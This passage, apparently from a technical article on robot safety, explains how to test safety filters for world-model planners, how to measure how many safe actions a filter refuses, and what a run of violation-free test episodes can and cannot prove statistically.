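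4. **Change the dynamics and delay the sensors.** Make the robot faster, heavier or more slippery in several steps, and deliver the observations several steps late. Report each condition separately.
5. **Remove a hazard from the training data and restore it in the test.** Add something unfamiliar but harmless as well, to check whether the planner avoids danger or simply everything new.

Starting every version from the same states makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the full planner fails in 2 starting states where the mean-only version succeeds, and the mean-only version fails in 12 where the full planner succeeds. If the two were equally safe, each of these 14 cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time.

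A filter can intervene often without reducing failures. In the block task, Seo and colleagues also tested a filter trained with COMBO, a conservative learning method. It replaced 55% of the actions, yet the arm failed as often as it did with no filter.

Engineers should separately measure the share of safe plans that are rejected. In a simulator, they can execute a sample of rejected plans and count how many are safe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a measure for filters that act on a world model's internal states. They group similar internal states and actions into cells and call the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one the "overlap". If 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 30%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then refuse at least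 30% of the safe actions to refuse every unsafe one. The overlap depends on the size of the cells (it drops to zero if every action has its own), so engineers can only use it to compare systems with equally fine cells.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filters in a visual navigation task, all with the same bound on the probability of accepting an unsafe action. The filter with a separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Comparing the safety bounds alone would not have shown these differences.

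### What zero violations prove

If an episode has probability p of a violation, n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that a clean test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean episodes | Violation rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
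| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 100 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a robot that runs 50 episodes a day would have a violation on most days. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have one about every 200 days, but ruling out a higher rate takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation. With 1,000 steps per episode and 15 steps per second, the test would take 23 days of continuous operation. If one violation occurs during the test, the number of episodes required rises to about 47,000.

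These numbers hold only if episodes are independent. Steps within an episode are not independent, so 100 clean episodes of 1,000 steps don't count as 100,000 clean trials. Episodes that share a trained model aren't fully independent either. If an engineer trains five ensembles and all of them pass, up to 45% of ensembles from the same training procedure could still be unsafe, however many episodes each one ran.

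The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 1% of episodes take place on an icy floor, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including no icy ones. To bound the violation rate on ice at 3%, the engineer needs 100 episodes on ice without a violation.

The calculation is also unreliable if the engineer chose the planner by its test result. Suppose 20 candidate planners each have a true violation rate of 3%. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is 62%. The engineer therefore has to test the chosen planner again on new episodes. The same applies to a planner repaired after a failure, because its earlier clean episodes came from a different system.
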